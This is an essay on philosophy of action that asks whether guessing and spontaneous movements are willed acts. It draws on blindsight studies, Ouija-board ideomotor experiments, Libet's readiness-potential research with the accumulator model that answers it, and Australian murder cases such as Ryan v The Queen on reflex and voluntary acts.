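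The trade-off theory fits these results well, but it does worse with a box whose four colours appear five, three, three and one times. It predicts that most people will name two colours, but they mostly named one or three. Quillien and his colleagues had predicted this result. They think a guess conveys a rough picture of the probabilities, in which the named colours are likelier than the rest. If red is the most common colour and blue and yellow tie for second, "red or blue" wrongly suggests that blue is likelier than yellow.

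*Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín 2022) argues that to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand. If Ann holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each, it is reasonable to think that Ann will win, although she probably won't. It is also reasonable to have no view. Holguín concludes that people often literally choose what they think.

If so, guessing involves more choice than the argument from guessing allows, though the choice is limited. Someone who knows the odds can choose between "Ajax" and "Ajax or Benji", or decline to guess. They can also say "Ember", but they can hardly make themselves think that Ember is the likeliest winner. People can also have a choice without making one. The man at the sink could have withheld judgment about the capital, but it never occurred to him.

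Holguín's view also weakens step 1. Someone can think for a whole afternoon that it will rain tomorrow, including while they are asleep, so thinking this is a state rather than an activity. Dorst and Mandelkern likewise say they are mainly interested in the state of having something as one's answer, not in the speech act. So the guessing that these theories describe need not be an action.

People can guess well or badly, but that does not by itself show that guessing is something they do. A knee jerk can be strong or weak but not irrational, whereas guessing "Ajax or Ember" can be irrational. Fears can be irrational too, though, and fear is not usually something people do. Similarly, a woman who sees rain running down the window comes to believe that it is raining. It would be irrational of her not to, but believing it is not an action she performs.

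A process can fit a rule without anyone following the rule. Dorst and Mandelkern compare a good guess to a filter that keeps the likelier answers and discards the others. A gravel sieve similarly keeps the larger stones, but nobody thinks this makes it an agent. Quillien's participants adjusted their guesses to the contents of the box, but they did so by clicking buttons, so we cannot learn from their behaviour whether unwilled guesses are actions.

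The norms do help with the earlier difficulty about the pupil of the eye, where a part of the person seemed to respond rather than the person. The man's guess depends on what he knows about Portugal and how he understood the question, and it can be unreasonable given his other beliefs. The guess is therefore *his* in a way that the narrowing of his pupils is not. But the woman's belief about the rain is hers in the same way, so this is not enough to make guessing an action.

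### Waiting for the answer

Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argues that little of our thinking is action. He describes wanting coffee and then wondering where the filter papers are, or knowing that he has to get to Charing Cross and finding himself thinking about the best route. He says thought often seems to be "a matter of things just happening". Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, sets out Strawson's reasons and tries to answer them.

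These examples are easy for him, since nobody supposes that people set out to have such thoughts. His claim about deliberate thinking is more surprising. He allows that people can set their minds to a problem, concentrate on it and bring their attention back when it wanders, but he thinks that after that they can only wait for something to come to them. The process is "ballistic", like a stone that nobody can steer once thrown. Since people do not control which thought arrives, its arrival is not an action.

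If Strawson is right, the argument from guessing fails. He would agree that the contestant did not will the name to come to mind, but he would add that its coming to mind was not something she did. She did set her mind to the question, which he counts as something people actively do. The same holds for the man at the sink, except that he did not even set his mind to anything.

Seli replies that Strawson asks for too much control. Strawson seems to think that a mental outcome is an action only if the person controls it directly, without first doing something else. Seli objects that people lack such control even over willing and concentrating, which Strawson accepts as actions. The requirement also looks doubtful for bodily actions, because a person who turns on a light by pressing a switch has still turned on the light.

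In *Mental Action*, Peacocke gives an account of how someone can think of a word on purpose. Her example comes from Mad Libs, a game in which players supply missing words for a story. A player who needs an adjective rejects any nouns that come to mind and keeps going until she thinks of "squishy". For Peacocke, a person acts intentionally when she guides what she does by an idea of what she means to do. The player guides her thoughts by the idea of finding an adjective, so she thinks of an adjective intentionally, even though she did not set out to think of "squishy".

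This is a good reply to Strawson. It also fits Alfred Mele's view of remembering, because Peacocke's player intends only to find a word of a certain kind. A contestant who thinks of Madrid, remembers that it is in Spain and goes on to Lisbon does much the same. Strawson could say that each word still comes to mind by itself, and that she only accepts or rejects it. But someone feeling in a bag for a key is certainly looking for it, even though they don't choose which object their fingers will meet next.

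However, the reply doesn't save the argument based on guessing. On this reply, finding the answer is an action because of what the player was trying to do, and volitionists expect to find the will in trying. If the name comes at once, as it did for the contestant who blurted it out, the player hasn't rejected or searched for anything, so Peacocke's reason for calling its arrival an action no longer applies.

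Strawson also relies on how thinking feels to him, and Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may have shaped that feeling. People usually perceive the time between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, which some psychologists take as a sign of feeling in control. In one of the experiments Seli cites, by Lynn and colleagues (2014), this shortening was weaker after participants read essays against free will. But the experiment tested bodily actions, and it does not show that Strawson's beliefs changed his experience of thinking. If beliefs can have this effect, other people may equally feel active in their thinking because they believe they are.

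### D.B. and the things he could not see

So far the guessers have known roughly why their answers seemed plausible. In some experiments, people guess well without having any idea why.

The best-known case is a patient called D.B. Because of a tumour, surgeons had removed his right visual cortex, the part of the brain that first receives most signals from the eyes. Afterwards he reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. But his eye surgeon, Michael Sanders, noticed that D.B. was better than expected at finding an outstretched hand on that side. Sanders told the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington, who contacted Lawrence Weiskrantz because he knew about similar findings in monkeys.

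In *Looking back*, Weiskrantz (2010) recalls testing D.B. with a method used on monkeys, which can't be asked what they see and so are made to choose between alternatives. In experiments published in 1974, Weiskrantz, Warrington and their colleagues presented something in D.B.'s blind area and had him pick one of the possible answers, even though he said he could not see it. He could tell X's from O's and lines at one angle from lines at another. According to Scientific American, he was right far more often than expected by chance, and he was astonished to hear it because he had thought his answers were random. Weiskrantz named the condition "blindsight".

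Other patients have done even better on some tasks. A man known as G.Y. lost almost all of the visual cortex on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. In some conditions he could say which way an object was moving with nearly 100% accuracy.

Most researchers conclude that people can use visual information on purpose without being conscious of it. Phillips disagrees in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. He thinks that patients with blindsight have some conscious vision left, but that it is so poor and so unlike ordinary sight that they do not report it as seeing.

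His explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can pick up a signal from how strong the signal must be before they say "yes". Kentridge and colleagues (1997) flashed a black disc to G.Y. in one of two short intervals and asked him which one. Suppose the disc gives him a visual impression of strength 5, an empty interval gives him one of strength 3, and he says he saw something only if the strength reaches 8. He will deny seeing anything in either interval, yet he can still pick the right one by choosing the stronger impression. So he could guess very well and sincerely deny seeing anything, even though he was faintly conscious of the disc.

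In a review of research on blindsight, Weiskrantz reports that patients can become more or less willing to say "yes" without becoming better or worse at detecting a light. This shows that their success is not just a product of how cautiously they answer. Phillips can accept this, since his theory already treats caution and sensitivity as separate. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, allow that his theory can explain some of the studies, but they do not think this rules out blindsight. The question is hard to settle because the main evidence about what patients experience is what they say, and Phillips argues that they may set a very high standard for saying that they see.

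Blindsight therefore leaves the will intact, though it may involve a loss of awareness. D.B. agreed to take part, understood that he had to choose, and gave his answers on purpose. He could have refused, or said "X" every time. On the usual view, he was unaware of the thing he was responding to, and so of any reason to prefer one answer. If Phillips is right, he may have been aware of that thing after all.

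The shape on the screen led to his answer only because the experimenters had asked him a question and he had agreed to guess, so it did not simply set off the answer as a tap sets off a knee jerk. Weiskrantz mentions that a patient's pupils also respond to things in the blind area, and that these responses closely follow what the patient can tell apart by guessing. The pupil responses and the guesses depend on much the same visual information, yet only the guesses are things the patient does. This difference is explained by his giving the answers in order to do what the experimenters asked. Awareness of what is on the screen cannot explain it, since he reports none in either case.

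D.B. did not, however, get the answers right intentionally in Peacocke's sense. She requires that the person's own idea of what they are doing guide their success, whereas D.B. thought he was picking at random. He said "X" intentionally, but from his point of view he was right by luck. The contestant's correct answer was similar, except that she could have explained why a European capital seemed worth a try.

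### Fingers on a pointer

A Ouija board is printed with the alphabet and the words "yes" and "no". Players ask a question and rest their fingers on a small pointer, which seems to glide to the answer by itself. The players are moving it, but they often think somebody else or a spirit is. This is a form of ideomotor action, like William James's getting out of bed. In *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, Gauchou, Rensink and Fels (2012) used the board to test whether people can use ideomotor actions to express knowledge that they cannot express by guessing.

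Twenty-seven students first answered 80 yes-or-no general knowledge questions on a computer, such as whether Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil. They then marked each answer as known or guessed. They were to choose "guessed" only if they had no idea of the answer.

Each student then sat down at a Ouija board with a second player, who secretly worked for the experimenters. After a few practice questions, the experimenter blindfolded both. The second player took off her blindfold and stopped touching the pointer, so the student moved it alone. The experimenter asked eight of the earlier questions and eight new ones. Later, the student answered the new ones on the computer too, so the researchers could compare two answers to each of the 16 questions.

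Gauchou and colleagues left six students out of the analysis, including two who pressed too hard for the pointer to move and one who moved it to the same answer every time. When the remaining 21 thought they were guessing, they got 50% of answers right on the computer, as expected by chance, and 65% right on the board. When they thought they knew the answer, they were about six points less accurate on the board than on the computer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

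The 65% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the eight repeated questions so that half of each student's earlier answers were right, so the 50% on the computer for those questions was a result of the selection. The new questions did not have this problem, and students scored at least as well on them with the board, but each student got only eight, and not all of their answers were guesses. With eight questions, a gap of 15 points amounts to one or two extra correct answers per student. The experimenter also asked each question and then placed the student's fingers on the pointer, so an experimenter who knew the answer could have given a slight push without meaning to. A database of replications, FORRT's *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, lists one attempt to repeat the result. Dienes and Moga (2021) used a pendulum instead of a board and found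 no sign that it revealed knowledge that ordinary answers did not.

The questions students thought they knew the answers to matter more for the strong volition claim, which does not depend on whether the 65% holds up. On those questions, a little over three quarters of the answers on the board matched those on the computer. The students had moved the pointer about 18 centimetres to the word they would have chosen anyway, but all of them said they had only been following it. They were at least a little surprised to learn that nobody else had been touching it.

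Unlike the blindsight patient D.B., who knew that he was answering but reported no awareness of what he was answering about, the students heard the questions but did not know that they were answering. They also did not intend to move the pointer, since they had been told to wait until it moved and then follow it. If any of the guesses discussed here are actions without an act of will, the students' guesses are the best candidates.

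A defender of the strong claim can deny that the students acted. In some respects their movements look more like something that happened to them than something they did. Once the pointer started moving, it went to its destination without changing direction, so there is little sign that anyone was correcting its course. Five students reported feeling responsible for the pointer at least once, but they put this down to muscle spasms from tiredness.

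The pointer's movement depended on the student's understanding of the question and on what they believed about the answer, as an ordinary reply does. A spasm would not take the pointer to "no" when the question was whether Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil. The students could presumably also have stopped the movement if someone had told them they were causing it. One student guessed that his thoughts could influence the pointer and spent most of each trial concentrating on where it was going, and his was the only pointer that changed course.

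This makes the students' case similar to the reader whose tongue moves without his noticing. They could control the movement, but did not know that any of it was theirs to control. It seems reasonable to say they answered the questions, though not intentionally. Someone who thinks an agent must guide an action throughout, and not just be able to step in, will be less sure.

### Wegner on the feeling of willing

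In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued from cases like the Ouija board that the experience of consciously willing an action is not direct evidence that a conscious thought caused it. He thought that unconscious processes cause the action, and that the feeling of having willed it is the mind's way of keeping track of what it has probably done.

If the feeling is only an estimate of this kind, it should sometimes be wrong in both directions. Ouija players move something without feeling that they do. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) looked for the opposite mistake in a study that Seli describes. Two people jointly moved a cursor around a screen showing about 50 small objects while they heard music and occasional words through headphones. About every 30 seconds they stopped the cursor on an object, and each privately rated from 0 to 100 how much they had intended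 the stop.

One of the two people was working for the experimenters, and on some trials she heard instructions through her headphones to force the cursor to stop on a particular object. The real participant heard the name of that object 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Although the other person had forced the stop, participants rated it as more intended the sooner it came after they heard the name. If they had thought of a swan just before the cursor stopped on one, for example, they were more inclined to feel that they had meant to stop there.

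The experiment shows that the feeling can mislead people when two of them share a cursor and neither can tell who is doing what. This doesn't show that the feeling is usually wrong, just as misjudging distances in fog doesn't show that people usually misjudge them. Wegner himself accepted that the feeling is often accurate and called it "the mind's compass".

Sharlow's *Yes, We Have Conscious Will* follows other critics in making a more basic objection. Wegner treats conscious will as a feeling, but the feeling of willing something is not the same as willing it. A person could have the feeling and will nothing, as in the cursor experiment, or will something without the feeling. Wegner's evidence is mostly about the feeling, so it leaves open whether willing causes what people do. Wegner himself allowed for an "empirical will" that does have effects.

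Sharlow also denies that unwilled movements such as those of Ouija players are actions. He imagines a man under deep anaesthetic whose arm reaches for a glass because someone is electrically stimulating his nerves. The arm moves exactly as it would if he were awake and thirsty, but he does not reach for the glass. This is surely right, and it shows that a movement can look like an action without being one. But the electricity bypasses everything the man knows and wants, whereas the students' answers on the board depended on what they knew, so Sharlow needs another reason to deny that they acted. If his only reason is that they did not will the movement, he is assuming the strong volition claim without defending it.

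The distinction between willing something and feeling that one wills it causes trouble for both sides of the dispute. Opponents of volition can no longer cite the students' sincere denial that they moved the pointer as proof that they did not will it to move, and the same applies to the contestant who felt no decision before she said "Lisbon". But Prichard believed in willing mainly because he thought people could become aware of it by reflecting on what they do. If people can feel that they intended a stop that somebody else forced, and feel no intention while pushing a pointer across a board, then reflecting on what willing feels like is a poor way to find out when it occurs.

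## Moving a finger at a moment of one's choosing

If introspection is a poor guide to when people will something, a clock and a recording of brain activity might be better. In the best-known experiments that use them, participants move a hand or finger whenever they like. They have no reason to move at one moment rather than the next, so interpreting the results depends partly on what an act of will could do in such a case.

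### Picking a can of soup

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish two ways of selecting something. People choose an option when they take it because they prefer it to the others, and pick one when they have no preference among the options but would rather take one than none. A shopper who wants tomato soup and finds a row of identical cans chooses the soup and picks the can.

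Picking may not require a will, even though a will might seem most useful there. In an old thought experiment, Buridan's ass starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because nothing favours either, whereas an animal with a will could supposedly will to go left. Suppose the shopper wills to take the third can because her eye fell on it first. Then where she was looking explains which can she took, and it could presumably have guided her hand without any willing in between. If nothing made her will to take the third can, she willed it by chance, and chance could just as well have guided her hand directly. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser compare a person who picks to a chance device.

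A volitionist can reply that the act of will sets the hand moving rather than selecting the can. The act must then come before any other brain process that starts the movement, and experimenters can try to test whether it does.

### Actions that come from within

Neuroscientists often use "volition" for something broader than a mental event of willing. Haggard (2019), in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, describes it as a capacity for action that the person generates internally, with simple reflexes at the opposite extreme.

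Haggard finds it hard to say what "internally" means. A sudden pain in the abdomen makes a man double up, and although the cause is inside him, we would hardly call this volitional. Voting seems highly volitional, yet it depends on many things outside the voter, such as what the candidates have done and even the order of names on the ballot paper. He suggests that reflexes and self-generated actions may differ only in how directly their causes lead to them. A vote, for example, draws together information from months or years.

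Haggard therefore lists further features of volition: a decision rather than a habit controls the action, the person has a goal or reason, the action is spontaneous, and the person is aware of initiating it. He thinks none of these is necessary, but several together may be enough. An action often has some of these features without the others. People vote for a reason, but not very spontaneously. Someone who flexes a finger at an arbitrary moment acts spontaneously, with no reason for choosing that moment. Findings about one kind of action may not apply to the other.

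### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that the electrical potential at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative, often for a second or more, before people move of their own accord. They called this the readiness potential. Researchers usually find it by averaging recordings from many movements, aligned at the moment of movement.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked whether people become aware of wanting to move equally early. Six students took part, though one supplied little usable data. Each watched a spot of light circle a screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, they flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. The researchers told them to let the urge appear on its own, without planning. Afterwards the students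 reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move or, in other series, of actually moving.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when students had planned some of the movements | 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 milliseconds |
| Student becomes aware of wanting to move | 204 milliseconds |
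| Student becomes aware of moving | 86 milliseconds |

For unplanned movements, Libet and colleagues usually round the start of the readiness potential to 550 milliseconds before the movement, which is about 350 milliseconds before the urge. In a few series without planning, the potential began later, and by one measure the gap between it and the urge was under 100 milliseconds. But in every series, the average potential began before the average reported urge.

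### From the timing to the conclusion

Libet (1999) later wrote that on the traditional view, the conscious will should appear before the readiness potential, or as it starts, and so command the brain to act. Haggard and Libet argued that if the conscious intention comes after the readiness potential starts, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not the cause.

1. The brain starts to bring about the movement when the readiness potential begins, about 550 milliseconds beforehand.
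2. The person becomes aware of wanting to move about 200 milliseconds beforehand.
3. The person wills the movement at the moment they become aware of wanting to move.
4. A cause cannot come after its effect.
5. So willing the movement does not start it.

The second step relies on what the students reported. To test how well they could use the clock, Libet and colleagues gave them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average the students placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early, though one placed them about 80 milliseconds too late. An error of this size would not close a gap of 350 milliseconds. However, nobody can measure the error for urges directly, because the true time of an urge is unknown. The students also reported moving before their muscles became active, and Wegner's cursor experiment suggests that outside cues can alter how much people feel they intended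 something. The figure of 200 milliseconds is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the order of events.

The third step is weaker. The students waited for an urge and said it came "out of nowhere", which sounds more like an itch than like what Reid called a determination of the mind. Sometimes they had an urge and did not move. If the will has to consent to a desire before the person acts, as McGinn thinks, the consent came after the urge, and nobody timed it. Libet and colleagues allowed for something similar, because they thought people could still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it. A volitionist could also say that the students willed the movement 550 milliseconds beforehand and only noticed later.

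Either reply is possible, but neither has independent evidence. Another result of the experiment is awkward for anyone who identifies willing with the felt urge. Three of the five students whose data Libet and colleagues used said that some of their flexes, usually a small number, had surprised them because they had felt no urge beforehand. Like the rest, these flexes were what the students had agreed to do.

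### A threshold and some noise

The first step says that the brain is already bringing about the movement when the readiness potential begins. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offer a different explanation. They suppose that a level of activity in the brain drifts up and down, and that the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. Their equation for the drift is

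dx = (I − kx)dt + cξ√dt

- The current level of activity is *x*, and *dx* is how much it changes during a very short time *dt*, which is a thousandth of a second in their simulations.
- *I* is a constant upward push. It represents a mild urgency, because participants know that they are supposed to move at some point in each trial.
- The term −*kx* is a leak. The higher the activity, the faster it drains away.
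- The last term is random noise. At each step the model draws a new random number *ξ*, which is as likely to be negative as positive, and *c* sets how large the effect is. The square root appears because random steps partly cancel out. A hundred of them typically move the activity ten times as far as one does, not a hundred times.

Schurger and colleagues set *I* to 0.11, *k* to 0.5 and *c* to 0.1, in arbitrary units, and the threshold to 0.298. Without noise, the activity would level off at *I/k*, which is 0.22. The push brings the activity near the threshold, but only a random fluctuation can take it across.

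Averaging backwards from these crossings produces a slow rise. Suppose a gambler bets £1 at a time on a fair coin and goes home as soon as she is £10 ahead. Each time she does, she was £9 ahead one toss before leaving, £8 ahead two tosses before, and either £7 or £9 ahead three tosses before. If we align many such evenings at the moment she leaves, her average winnings climb towards £10. Yet nothing happened ten tosses from the end to make her leave, and when she was £8 ahead, she was as likely to lose the next toss as to win it. The average climbs because we included only stretches that ended at £10 and left out the times she reached £8 or £9 and then fell back.

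Researchers who study the readiness potential select their recordings in the same way, since they average only stretches that end in a movement. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment earlier, so a stretch that ends at the threshold will usually have been fairly close to it just before. The average then rises gradually even if no stretch contains an early decision. (The recorded potential becomes more negative, so Schurger and colleagues turn the model's curve upside down to compare them.)

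Libet and colleagues anticipated a theory like this in 1983. They argued that some bias would still have to start when the average readiness potential begins, so the brain would still initiate the act before the person was aware of it. This does not follow, because the gambler's average winnings begin to climb even though her coin is fair throughout and no bias starts at that point. The push *I* in the model of Schurger and colleagues is also constant.

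To test the model, they had participants press a button at arbitrary moments while watching a clock. They chose the values in the equation to match how long people waited before pressing. With the same values, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential until 150 milliseconds before the press. In a second task, a click sometimes told participants to press at once. Nobody could predict the click, but when participants responded especially fast, their brain activity had been more negative in the half second before the click. The model predicts this, because activity that happens to be near the threshold reaches it sooner.

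On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the press, which is roughly when participants report the urge. Schurger and colleagues conclude that people feel no earlier urge because there has been no earlier decision. They add that their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does. *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out that the potential would still come before awareness on their theory, but only in the way that being £8 ahead comes before the gambler's going home. She can be £8 ahead without having decided to go.

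### Giving away a thousand dollars

The accumulator model fits picking better than choosing. If people have a reason to prefer one option, that reason should drive the decision more than noise does. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Eighteen people first rated charities, then saw the names of two at a time and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In some blocks of trials, they were choosing which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 whichever key they pressed.

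When the choice mattered, people took 2.3 seconds on average and 91% of the time chose the charity they had rated higher. When it did not matter, they took one second and chose that charity 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses, but none that differed reliably from zero before the consequential ones.

The first analysis left open whether the potential before consequential presses was absent or only much weaker. A second analysis, which measured the change from a different starting point, gave moderate evidence that it was absent. However, five of the 18 participants showed a significant downward trend before consequential presses, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The difference in decision speed does not seem to explain the result, since the pattern remained when Maoz and colleagues compared each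 person's faster consequential decisions with their slower arbitrary ones.

This makes it hard to treat the readiness potential as the general sign of an unconscious decision, because it was weak or absent when people decided about the $1,000. Those decisions were not necessarily conscious, though. Maoz and colleagues suggest that a different part of the brain compares the charities' values, and it could do so unconsciously. Their arbitrary task also differs from Libet's, since participants pressed as soon as they had picked a key and did not wait for an urge.

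### Interrupting people before they move

Researchers still disagree about whether the readiness potential is only noise. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues let participants skip a long wait for a target whenever they liked, and compared this with skipping on instruction. Before people skipped by choice, their brain activity became more similar from one trial to the next. An accumulator model could reproduce this only if the noise also decreased before the movement. That decrease would be an early change, unlike anything that happens before the toss of a fair coin. It suggests that some preparation takes place, but a person can prepare to act without yet having decided to act now.

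Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, avoided Libet's clock. Students waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they wanted. If they heard a tone first, they had to refrain from pressing and say whether they had already been preparing to move. Some earlier experiments with interruptions had found a readiness potential only when people answered yes, as if it marked the start of a conscious intention.

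Gavenas and colleagues, however, found that brain activity before the tone was much the same whether students said yes or no, and their analysis favoured no difference by about eleven to one. The potential was stronger before tones that came too late for the student to stop moving. When the researchers counted these trials as "yes" answers, an apparent link with awareness returned, so movements already under way may explain the earlier findings.

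Gavenas and colleagues then simulated several theories. If an unconscious decision starts the readiness potential and people report whether it has started, the potential should be larger before "yes" answers, but it was not. The best match was a noisy accumulator in which the answer depends on whether activity keeps rising just after the tone. If this is right, people who say they were preparing to move are partly reporting what happened after the tone. But the researchers compared only a few theories and adjusted some of the settings by hand, and the brain data came from 20 students. Their result is better evidence against the older theory than for the model they prefer.

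Liljenström (2025), in *Circular causality in volition*, says there is a consensus that readiness potentials precede voluntary actions. The claim is reasonable for movements made at arbitrary moments, but too general if Maoz and colleagues are right about decisions that matter.

### An act of will before each movement

Libet's experiment does not establish that the brain starts a movement before the person wills it, because the start of the readiness potential may not mark the start of any process in the brain. A defender of the strong volition claim could even welcome the accumulator model. If the act of will is the crossing of the threshold, it happens at about the time people report the urge to move, and every movement of this kind includes an act of will.

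But this kind of volition explains little of what volitionists wanted it to explain. In the model, a random fluctuation determines when the crossing happens. Schurger and colleagues note that crayfish show a similar build-up before they start walking unprompted, and propose the same explanation. So if crossing a threshold counts as willing, crayfish may will their walks too. And if Carruthers is right that the crossing is a passive event, it doesn't explain why a flex is the student's own doing. A better explanation is that she agreed to flex her hand at some point and could have kept it still. She chose to agree for a reason, but her agreement, like the decision to resist Hammond's pull, was a plan for later.

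If an act of will is instead something people are aware of before each movement, the surprise flexes count against the strong claim. Only three people reported them, a few times in all, and someone might have felt an urge and forgotten it at once. But the students were watching for their urges in order to time them, which people hardly ever do in ordinary life. If they missed some even then, it is hard to believe that people feel an act of will before every movement.

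None of this shows that people lack the capacity to will. The participants understood the instructions, waited for the first turn of the clock, let some urges pass, and usually stopped when they heard a tone. In the charity experiment, they gave the money where they thought it should go. An opponent would have to show that the participants' decisions made no difference to what they did, and timing an urge to flex a wrist cannot show that. Libet and colleagues said that their evidence did not exclude conscious control when people deliberate first. The experiments therefore don't count against the weak volition claim, that only a being able to will can act. They don't support it either, because everyone in them could presumably will.

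The experiments do not test the reflex claim. A purely reflexive system does the same thing whenever it receives the same stimulus, whereas the students watched the same clock in every trial and moved at different times. Such variation is not by itself a sign of a will, since a bacterium also tumbles at irregular moments in water that never changes.

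## A robber's trigger finger

Criminal courts sometimes have to decide whether a defendant willed a movement. They have no recordings of brain activity, so they go by what people say and by the circumstances. In an Australian murder case, a robber claimed that he had fired a rifle by reflex, and the judges had to decide whether a willed act of his had caused the death.

### The shot at Carramar

On 10 March 1965, Robert Ryan took a sawn-off rifle into a service station at Carramar, New South Wales, while an accomplice waited with a motorcycle. He planned to tie up the attendant, Noel Taylor, before leaving. The High Court of Australia's *Murray v The Queen* (2002) recounts that Ryan kept the loaded and cocked rifle pointed at Taylor with one hand while he tried to tie him up with the other. Taylor moved suddenly, Ryan's finger pressed the trigger, and the bullet hit Taylor in the neck and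 killed him. Ryan said he had been startled and had not meant to fire.

Ryan offered to plead guilty to manslaughter, but the prosecution refused and the jury convicted him of murder. In *Ryan v The Queen* (1967), he asked the High Court for leave to appeal. Murder requires a willed act that causes death, and Ryan argued that the only act that killed Taylor was a reflex. All five judges turned him down, though they disagreed about what was wrong with the argument.

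Chief Justice Barwick took the reflex claim most seriously. He thought Ryan might have fired to harm Taylor, only to frighten him, in a panic with no particular aim, or by a reflex movement of the finger. He accepted that a jury could find that a reflex press of the trigger was unwilled. But the jury could also decide that pointing the gun, which Ryan had clearly done on purpose, was the act that caused Taylor's death.

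Justices Taylor and Owen thought it impossible to separate pressing the trigger from everything that led up to it, including loading and cocking the rifle, failing to apply the safety catch, and pointing the rifle, with a finger on the trigger, at a man who might well resist. Justice Menzies also refused to confine the act to pressing the trigger.

Justice Windeyer agreed that the shooting was "a complex of acts", but he thought that pressing the trigger was itself voluntary. In his view, phrases such as "reflex action" do not apply to a fully conscious man who has aimed a loaded rifle at someone with his finger on the trigger. If such a man fires in response to a sudden threat, the shot is a probable and foreseeable result of what he has already done, and "in that sense a voluntary act". Windeyer conceded that the man might not have fired given time to think, but he doubted that an act is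 involuntary merely because the mind worked quickly.

This argument confuses quick actions with reflexes. A guard who sees an attacker and instantly shoots at him has acted quickly, and McGinn would call the shot a reaction. Someone whose startled hand closes on a trigger, but would have closed just as hard on a torch, has not aimed at anything. The startled shot is not an action just because it was foreseeable. A patient who lets a doctor tap her knee can foresee the kick, but this does not make the kick something she does, though it may make her responsible for the damage if she has put a vase in front of her foot.

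### Why it was murder

The judges found a willed act that caused the death among Ryan's earlier acts, but he was guilty of murder rather than manslaughter because of how New South Wales defined murder. At the time, a killing could be murder without any intention to kill or injure, for example if it happened during a crime punishable by life imprisonment, as Ryan's armed robbery was. The prosecution therefore did not have to prove that he meant to fire.

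Without a robbery, pointing the gun may not be enough for murder. In Queensland, William Murray said he had picked up a loaded shotgun to frighten a guest out of his house, and that the gun went off after something hit him on the head. Under the state's criminal code, people are not responsible for an act that occurs "independently of the exercise of the person's will". Justice Gaudron noted that merely pointing the gun might make Murray guilty of manslaughter but not murder, because under the code, causing death by a reckless or obviously dangerous act was not enough for murder. Causing death by a dangerous act in pursuit of an unlawful purpose was murder, which would cover a robbery like Ryan's, but she treated that as a different situation.

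Justices Gummow and Hayne held that even if the blow had startled Murray into pulling the trigger, the act was not independent of his will. They thought the relevant act was discharging a loaded gun, which consisted of loading, cocking, pointing and firing it, and that Murray had willed this set of movements as a whole. Justice Kirby disagreed. He thought that a jury could find the last movement unwilled even though Murray had plainly willed the earlier ones. (The court ordered a new trial, mainly because the trial judge had misled the jury about the burden of proof.)

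Gummow and Hayne's view is hard to accept if "willed as a whole" means that Murray willed each part. Someone who carries a tray of glasses across a room and drops it when a door slams has willed most of the movements, but not the dropping. A better defence of their approach is that a person can do something by means of events they do not will. A hunter who sets a trap kills the animal, although the hunter may be asleep when the trap closes. Similarly, if Ryan was telling the truth, he killed Taylor by aiming a cocked rifle at him, and the movement of his finger was part of how the killing happened.

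The High Court of Australia's *Koani v The Queen* (2017) reaches a similar result. Christopher Koani loaded a shotgun and pointed it at his partner, and it fired and killed her. Someone had shortened the part of the hammer that a shooter pulls back, so a finger could easily slip off it. The gun could also fire once the hammer had moved 10 millimetres, short of the 16.8 needed to cock it fully. The trial judge told the jurors that a willed act was a "pretty specific concept" and gave the muscular action of squeezing the trigger as an example. The judge also told them that if they thought Koani's finger might have slipped, they could still convict him of murder for handling the gun negligently while intending to kill.

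The High Court rejected this alternative, because murder cannot rest on an unwilled act, and ordered a new trial. But it also thought the trial judge had defined the act too narrowly. A jury could find that loading the gun, pointing it and pulling back the hammer were connected, willed acts that caused the death, even if Koani's finger then slipped. The jury would still have to decide whether he had meant to kill his partner or only to frighten her.

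### An act as a willed movement

In many legal systems, a person is guilty of a crime only if they acted voluntarily or failed to do something they had a duty to do. A well-known version of this rule is Section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. It requires conduct that *includes* a voluntary act, or the omission of an act of which the person was physically capable. Reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, and conduct under hypnosis don't count as voluntary acts, and neither does any other movement that does not come from the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". Because the conduct need only include a voluntary act, someone who knows he has seizures and drives anyway can be guilty of what happens when he has one.

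British judges use similar examples. In the House of Lords case *Bratty v Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), Lord Denning described an involuntary act as one "done by the muscles without any control by the mind", such as a spasm or a reflex. Lawyers often call such cases automatism.

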